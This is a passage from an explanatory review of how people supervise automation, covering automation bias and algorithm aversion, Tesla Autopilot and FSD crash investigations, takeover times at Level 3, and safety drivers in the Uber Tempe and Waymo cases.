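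The objection is weaker for the wrong prompts, because the student knew exactly when to look and one glance was enough. The glance would have changed her response only about one time in sixteen, but it took almost no effort.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that such concepts are scientific because researchers can measure them separately from the failure they are supposed to explain and use them to make falsifiable predictions. Eye-tracking offers a way to measure complacency separately. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft, then let it miss one. Controllers who also missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who spotted it.

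This answers the charge of circularity fairly well, since where people look doesn't depend on the outcome. It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because someone who looks less than a colleague may still be looking as much as they should. People may miss the machine's failure because they are being lazy or because they are dividing their attention sensibly. Telling them to try harder might help in the first case, but in the second it will only take attention away from something else.

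### Are trained people any better?

Most of the classic experiments used students, and professionals might do better. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age from nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

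In the easier rounds, where people had enough information to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they can't prove it.

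The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. They were right 77% of the time in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what people would score by guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The groups still differed after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test later, in 2025 rather than 2022, by which time many more people had used AI.

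A more serious limitation is that the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people treat a machine that has been right for months. It also couldn't measure missed events, because participants always answered before any advice appeared.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at why some experiments find automation bias and others don't. They counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four of the latter had experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. Several of the others used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies with experts on familiar tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.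 (The groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the count is approximate.)

This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to police officers, but it is weaker evidence that officers are safe from automation bias. Studies of experts tend to be small, so they can easily miss a real effect. The online workers also had to predict the future more often than the experts did. That is harder than judging what is in front of you, and Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the difficulty adds to automation bias. Some officers also have to predict reoffending as part of their work.

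A wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced specialists doing their own kind of task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Experience still helped a great deal, as the least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

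Expertise also helps less when people stop paying attention than when a machine gives them bad advice. Knowing how to read a scan helps a radiologist reject a wrong suggestion, but driving skill is little help to someone who isn't looking at the road.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people trust their own judgment over an algorithm's advice even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. It leads to harmful overrides. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, some of them wrong, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

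Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

The same person can trust a machine too much and later too little. A driver may stop checking her car's steering for months because it has never gone wrong. Then the car brakes hard for a bridge's shadow, and for the next week she takes over whenever she sees a bridge. Frequent false alarms also reduce trust, and people begin to ignore the real ones. This can happen even with an accurate detector if what it detects is rare enough.

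In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. It is hard to tell from these rates how common algorithm aversion is because, as they acknowledge, a person who keeps her answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine.

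The figures are also supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they probably include trials in which the two agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials. If all of those were disagreements, cadets and the AI would have agreed in almost none of the trials. So the "rejections" probably include many people who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it. The result for wrong advice is less affected, because only people who started with the right answer could switch to a wrong one.

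## Can a driver supervise a partly automated car and take over in time?

A driver using driver assistance (Level 2) has to watch a car that seldom needs her to intervene, then act within seconds when it does. Most drivers manage this most of the time, but a sizeable minority fail, some while looking straight at the danger.

### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it anyway

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo Cars employees on a Swedish test track. None of them worked on developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. For half an hour, the Volvo steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, and the driver had about three seconds before reaching the obstacle.

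The first 30 drivers got only brief instructions, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself in time. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, the longest glance lasted nearly 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had a car that would not brake for the obstacle, but they had more help. All of them got a warning when they looked away for too long. Sixty also had half an hour of training, including a video of the system failing to detect something in the road, and half of those 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel. The warnings kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle.

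Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but could put their hands where they liked. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that holding the wheel helped. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) examined the drivers' reactions step by step and found that those who had to hold the wheel didn't respond any sooner.

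Most of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among the drivers who avoided a crash. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying themselves. Several had thought about acting but waited too long to see what the car would do. Victor and colleagues compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

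Their summary slightly overstates the finding by describing all 21 drivers who crashed as having had their eyes on the obstacle. The five who crashed without the training did watch the road for the whole of the last five seconds. But about six of the 16 who crashed after the training glanced away at some point in those five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who got past safely. Looking away therefore mattered, but it can't account for most of the crashes.

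The experiment had no group that drove by hand, so we don't know how many people would have hit the bag anyway. The drivers also knew they were in a test, with two test leaders in the car, and a few said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, did include manual driving. With Level 2 on, drivers made their first manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision, although there was little sign that they had looked at the hazard later. When they drove by hand, most had begun to respond before the hazard developed.

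### Where drivers look, and whether they crash more

On real roads, drivers look away more often and for longer when assistance is switched on, and they do more things other than driving, according to research reviewed in *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024). The review was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In one of the studies it covers, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system. Drivers looked at the road less before they took over than afterwards, and they didn't make up for it by looking ahead for longer between glances away.

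Drivers seem to disengage more as they get used to partial automation. In a four-week trial by Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), drivers who used a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Some of this may be harmless, since people tend to use these systems on easy stretches of motorway where there is less to look at. We can't tell from glances alone whether drivers crash more.

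Cicchino used police reports from 17 American states to study crashes involving cars with partial automation. Nissan Rogues with the carmaker's Level 2 system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking. But they also had 43% fewer on slow local roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on, so the system may not explain the motorway difference. People who paid for the option may simply have driven differently or in different places. For BMWs, Level 2 made no clear difference to how often cars left their lane.

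The insurers' Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) was more hopeful in an early bulletin, which interpreted its claims data as evidence that Nissan's system was preventing crashes. By July 2024 its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), had become less optimistic. Its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

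These figures don't show that Level 2 is dangerous either, but they could easily fail to show it if it were. In one Volvo trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had the system on for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles. If it had doubled their risk of crashing whenever it was on, their overall motorway crash rate would have risen by only 8% to 20%. The BMW estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 17%. The cars also had early versions of the systems, from 2019 or before.

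In the same study, the result for automatic emergency braking was much clearer. Rogues with it had about half as many motorway rear-end crashes as those without. This system reverses the roles, since the person drives while the machine monitors the road, without getting bored, and brakes when she fails to.

### What the Autopilot investigation found

By then, American regulators had collected reports of hundreds of crashes in which a driver was supposed to be supervising the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. It expanded the investigation in 2022, under the number EA22-002, and closed it in April 2024.

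Tesla's Autopilot combines lane-keeping steering with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the agency's investigation, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145 the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111 the driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident.

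Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
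| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds to react, plenty of time for an attentive driver to brake, but few of them used it. The cars recorded what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of those, the driver braked in the last second or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. In one of the fatal crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y drove at highway speed into the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

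These percentages cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often drivers fail to correct Autopilot, which is *h* in the earlier formula. They do show that at least some of the drivers who crashed could have done something.

The drivers had also passed Autopilot's attention test, which relied on signs of hands on the wheel. Fortune (2022) reported that, at an earlier stage of the inquiry, drivers in many cases had their hands on the wheel and still took no action. It also reported that, in the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before the crash.

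The 111 accidental switch-offs were overrides that the drivers didn't intend. A driver who pushed the wheel hard enough turned off the automated steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving. If she didn't notice, the car drifted out of its lane. The agency had detailed data on 55 of these crashes, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds of the switch-off. The attention check, which requires drivers to prove that their hands are on the wheel, may have contributed. One Tesla owner quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study, found it hard to pass the check without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

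NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with a weak check on the driver. In the other makers' cars it tested, steering assistance resumed by itself after the driver nudged the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched off, which discourages people from taking part in the driving. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that nobody needs to be in control.

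In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autopilot, about two million in the United States, and sent out software with stronger warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether that remedy was good enough.

### Tesla's newer system

Tesla has since put most of its effort into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD handles junctions and traffic lights as well as motorways, but it is still a Level 2 system.

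In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In most incidents, the car drove through a red light or into an oncoming lane. In some cases the car seems to have stopped at a red light and then moved off while it was still red.

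A dangerous manoeuvre by the car itself is harder for a supervising driver to handle than the situations in most of the Autopilot crashes. A lorry across the road is visible for several seconds, but even an attentive driver has nothing to react to until the car starts the manoeuvre. NHTSA is therefore asking whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", and whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

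FSD relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when glare or dust has impaired them and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a separate investigation of nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to recognise the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

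In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars, and the agency is looking at six more incidents. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so the agency suspects that some went unreported. Electrek noted at the time that a third federal inquiry, into how Tesla reports crashes, was already under way. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described new entries in the federal records, which are heavily redacted. Such an entry shows that the system was reported as switched on, but not what the system did wrong or whether the driver had a chance to correct it.

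### What miles per crash leaves out

Tesla reports that its cars travel farther between crashes with the automation on than with it off, but these figures measure the car and the driver together. Suppose one car would crash every 10,000 miles without driver intervention, and its driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. Another would crash every 100,000 miles, and its driver prevents nine in ten. Both would go a million miles between crashes, even though the first car has a much worse system and the second has a less attentive driver.

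The comparison with ordinary driving is also skewed because drivers use assistance mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile. In 2021, American interstates carried 26% of the traffic but had only 10% of the crashes, according to figures Cicchino cites, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate on other roads. A system that people used only on interstates would look about three times as safe as driving elsewhere even if it did nothing. When Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the share of freeway driving, the gap between driving with and without Autopilot shrank.

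Drivers also choose when to use the system. If a driver switches it off before difficult roadworks, those miles and any crash there count as manual driving.

The counts are incomplete and leave out most of the smaller collisions. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device has gone off, and that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes American police record. A car with a damaged antenna or no phone signal may report nothing. The missing crashes don't necessarily favour one column over the other.

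### What happens in a takeover

With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver is allowed to stop watching the road, and the car has to alert her when she needs to take over. Suppose she is answering an email at 130 km/h when the alarm sounds. She has to notice the alarm, understand that it is meant for her, put the phone down and look up. Because she lost track of the traffic while using her phone, she then has to work out where the other cars are, how fast they are going and why the alarm sounded. Only then can she sensibly decide whether to brake or change lanes, and she has to do it smoothly in a car she hasn't steered for half an hour.

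*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, if the alarm used sound or vibration, and if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers' times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

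Takeover times vary partly because some drivers were in more of a hurry than others. A driver who isn't in danger may finish her sentence before she puts the phone down, so taking 20 seconds doesn't mean she needed that long. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) without any emergency, individual drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The short times, however, come from people who knew they were in an experiment, and many of them expected something to happen.

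At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second, or about 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car travels about another 81 metres before it stops, for a total of about 180 metres. If she takes ten seconds to take over, the car travels 361 metres before she starts braking.

Most studies measure takeover time until the driver first brakes or steers, and some only until her hands reach the wheel. Neither means that she is back in control. Grabbing the wheel is quick and nearly automatic, and she can do it while still trying to make out what is in front of her. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, during which a car at 130 km/h travels well over a kilometre. Hurrying drivers doesn't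 solve this. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared warnings five and seven seconds before an obstacle and found that drivers given the shorter warning decided faster but generally less well.

### Ten seconds and then a stop

The international rules for Level 3 cars account for a driver who doesn't take back control. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. It first limited them to 60 km/h, and since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h.

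When the car reaches something it can't handle, it must alert the driver to take over and keep driving in the meantime. The alert must intensify within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin to stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may begin sooner if something has seriously failed. When the problem is predictable, such as the end of the motorway, the alert must come early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it.

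At 130 km/h, the car would cover 361 metres during the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so it would stop about 520 metres after the first alarm. The driver doesn't have to do anything during that time. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, because the driver may be reading email. A Level 2 car isn't required to do this, which is the main reason takeover times measured at one level are a poor guide to safety at the other.

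Holding the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is paying attention, so under the regulation, taking the wheel after a takeover request doesn't by itself switch the system off. The car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by using a camera to check where she is looking. She can still override the system deliberately by steering or braking.

A stopped car can still be unsafe, because traffic behind it may be travelling at motorway speed. The rules make the outcome depend less on the driver's reaction, but they move some of the risk to people in the vehicles behind.

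Very few people have been able to buy a Level 3 car. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and later raised the system's top speed to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with an option on the 7 Series that works up to 60 km/h. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it presented in January 2026, and the press has reported a similar decision by BMW for the updated 7 Series. Chinese regulators approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for limited trials in Chongqing and Beijing. As a result, almost everything known about Level 3 takeovers comes from simulators and test tracks.

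### The corrections nobody records

Crash investigations make drivers look worse at supervising than they are, because successful corrections rarely leave a record. If a driver sees the car drifting towards a barrier and steers it back, the car may log that she took over, but the log won't show that she prevented a crash.

There is some evidence that drivers often take over in time. In the Volvo experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, though they had only three seconds to react after half an hour of flawless driving. When the car drifted into the next lane earlier in the drive, ten of the 16 drivers who experienced it steered back. Of the 58 incidents with FSD that led to the 2025 investigation, 44 ended without a crash. Luck and other road users must have helped in some of those, but the driver probably prevented the crash in others.

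Some errors are also easy to correct. After owners complained that their Teslas braked suddenly at speed with nothing in front of them, NHTSA investigated and closed the case, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it said this did not mean there was no defect. A driver who feels the car slow down for no reason knows at once that something is wrong and can press the accelerator, but she gets no such warning when the car fails to brake.

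Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, studied nearly 19,000 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off in 21 privately owned Teslas. They concluded that these drivers stayed alert enough to supervise the car and did not trust the system so much that their supervision suffered. Their sample has the opposite bias from the regulator's because it consists of moments when the driver took over, so it is unlikely to include drivers who should have taken over and didn't. The owners were also early adopters, who may have been unusually interested in what the car could do.

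Without a count of the dangerous errors that drivers corrected, we can't tell from the 211 frontal crashes how often drivers prevented a crash. There would be 211 crashes if drivers had prevented a crash in 99% of about 21,000 dangerous situations, or in half of 422.

Unnecessary takeovers at Level 2 also usually do little harm, because the driver only has to drive by hand for a while. Overrides that cause a crash seem to be rare on motorways, apart from the ones drivers make without noticing.

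## Do trained safety drivers prevent crashes, and how do cars fare without them?

Trained safety drivers seem to prevent crashes, though the evidence comes mostly from a company's own simulations. Some driverless cars now crash far less often than ordinary human drivers, but that comparison doesn't show whether a safety driver would make them safer.

Researchers usually can't tell whether a takeover in a privately owned car prevented a crash. But test cars record the position and speed of everything around them, so engineers can replay the scene on a computer without the driver's action and see whether a crash follows. This is called counterfactual simulation.

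### Replaying the scene without the driver

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, applied this method to a year of testing around Phoenix, Arizona. The simulation starts when the safety driver took over, with the car at its real position and speed. The software the car was running that day then drives for a few more seconds using the recorded sensor data. If the car's simulated path overlaps with the real path of another road user, a crash might have happened without the takeover.

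An overlap in the replay doesn't prove that the car would have crashed, because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car was going to slow down for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the safety driver saw that the pedestrian wasn't about to cross and kept up the speed. The motorist behind had no reason to brake, so when the car slows down in the replay, the motorist's recorded path runs through it. Waymo therefore replaces that path with a model of how people brake or swerve after a realistic delay. If the vehicles still touch, engineers estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

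In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and had 19 contacts with other road users, many of them at very low speed. In a simulation without the drivers' takeovers, there were 46 contacts, so the drivers prevented 27 and made two others milder. (The paper's total of 47 includes a crash in another 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.) Of the 29 contacts the drivers prevented or made milder, 16 would probably have injured nobody and five would have been severe enough to set off an airbag. None would have been likely to cause life-threatening injuries.

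By this estimate, the safety drivers cut contacts by more than half. But they prevented only roughly one contact every 226,000 miles, which is about as far as the average American drives in 18 years.

The estimate depends on guesses about what other people would have done. Late one night, a car came towards a Waymo in the Waymo's lane. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the oncoming driver was impaired or exhausted and would have kept going, but he might have swerved at the last moment. The simulation can also miss crashes, because each model produces only one response to a given situation. A near miss in the simulation could have been a crash if the real driver had been looking at his phone.

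Waymo also owns the simulator and keeps its models of human behaviour private, so outsiders can't rerun the test. It hopes to remove its safety drivers, which gives it an interest in finding that they prevent few crashes. The paper describes no crash caused by a takeover, but such a crash might not have been counted, since a person would have been driving by then. The results also provide little evidence about ordinary owners of partly automated cars, because Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness.

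### Tempe: the safety driver who didn't take over

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

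| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system first detected the pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognised an emergency but held back for a second |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver began to steer |

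The car was still going 39 mph when it hit her. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. By the time it recognised the emergency, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when that would only soften a collision, and relied on the safety driver to brake instead.

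The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

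The safety driver was streaming a television show. She had looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The safety driver had already supervised the car on this route 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. A camera in the car recorded her, but the company rarely checked such recordings. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the car, so she had more to do and nobody was there to notice that she wasn't watching the road. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

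The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its staff and failure to deal with automation complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

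### Mountain View: the safety driver who did

Seven months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo safety driver in Mountain View, California, saw a car to his left move abruptly towards his lane. He took control and steered into the lane on his right, where he hit a motorcyclist who had just pulled out from behind to pass him. GearBrain's *Self Driving Cars* puts the Waymo's speed at about 21 mph and reports that the motorcyclist went to hospital.

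According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the software had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In the company's simulation, the software slowed, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. If that is right, the override was harmful. But Waymo had an obvious interest in blaming the human, and its account has too little detail to check the simulation.

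A crash after a takeover doesn't by itself show that the takeover was a mistake. Before the Tempe crash, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of one of Uber's safety drivers. He steered away and hit a parked car, which may well have been better than hitting the oncoming vehicle.

Closer supervision of safety drivers might have prevented the Tempe crash, but probably not the one in Mountain View, where the driver was alert and reacted quickly. He saw the danger on his left but not the motorcycle, and he had no time to check for it. Safety drivers told to take over more quickly may make more mistakes of this kind.

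### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement happens when the automated driving switches off, usually because the safety driver takes over. California's testing rules required companies to report certain disengagements each year, and journalists often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Most disengagements have nothing to do with an imminent crash. In Waymo's Phoenix data, 29 disengagements led to contact in simulation and more than 99.9% did not, so there must have been more than 29,000 in total. This total uses a broader definition of disengagement than California's and includes many routine ones. Even when something alarming happens, the takeover may be unnecessary. Waymo (2021) describes a cyclist who fell in front of one of its cars in Arizona. The safety driver took over, but in simulation the software also responded safely.

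A company can have many disengagements because its software is bad, its safety drivers are cautious or it tests on difficult streets. It can reduce the number by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which may make testing more dangerous. The count also treats the takeover in Mountain View the same as one that prevents a crash. In Tempe, no disengagement happened when one was needed, so a low count can be a sign of inattentive drivers.

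### Waymo's record without drivers

Waymo's taxis now operate without a safety driver. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
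|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections. The smallest drop was 48%, for rear-end collisions.

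The human figures come from police reports and traffic estimates. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and leaves out motorways. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, are not reported to the police. This correction widens the gap, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

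Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this method in peer-reviewed comparisons published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2024, covering 7.1 million miles, and in 2025, covering 56.7 million. Waymo staff did much of this research, but the company publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data because Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Quartz also overstates how close the comparison is by saying that the human drivers were on identical routes at the same time. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, because its traffic estimates are annual averages. The company acknowledges that its cars haven't driven far enough for it to compare fatal crashes separately.

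The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, as well as people in old cars. This is a fair standard for asking whether Waymo's taxis improve on today's traffic, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. A similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers is much harder because nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive in that state.

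Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Austin's school district documented 23 times when a Waymo illegally passed a school bus. The violations continued after Waymo updated its software in December 2025 to stop them. In November 2026, the federal regulator opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). An attentive safety driver would probably have stopped for many of those buses, since school buses are large, brightly coloured and easy to recognise.

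### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a queuing car and run across the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

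This counterfactual simulation works in the other direction, replacing the machine with an imaginary human. Waymo says the model is peer-reviewed but doesn't show the calculation for this crash. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

The comparison seems plausible as a claim about reaction time, but it doesn't establish whether a careful person would have been going 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet earlier, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before it reached her. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether they keep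 to the speed limit.

A safety driver could hardly have helped once the girl appeared, because the car started braking before a person could have moved a foot to the pedal. To help, the driver would have had to slow the car earlier, when she saw the children and the queue.

### Tesla's monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, whom it called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals, so the monitor couldn't cause a swerve like the one in Mountain View or steer around a hazard. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla put its employees in the driver's seat. In January 2026, it began offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

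It is hard to tell what Tesla's monitors achieved. Tesla blacked out the crash descriptions in its early reports to the federal regulator, so outsiders couldn't see whether a monitor had stepped in, or had done so too late. Tesla also doesn't appear to have published a simulation of the crashes its monitors prevented. A crash rate from these rides measures the car and the monitor together, so it isn't comparable with Waymo's driverless figures.

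### The test nobody has run

A company could measure what a safety driver adds by running identical cars with the same software on the same streets and choosing at random which ones carry a safety driver. None of the comparisons above does this. Companies remove the driver when they think the software is good enough, and they start in places it handles well. Driverless miles would therefore look safer than supervised ones even if safety drivers prevented many crashes.

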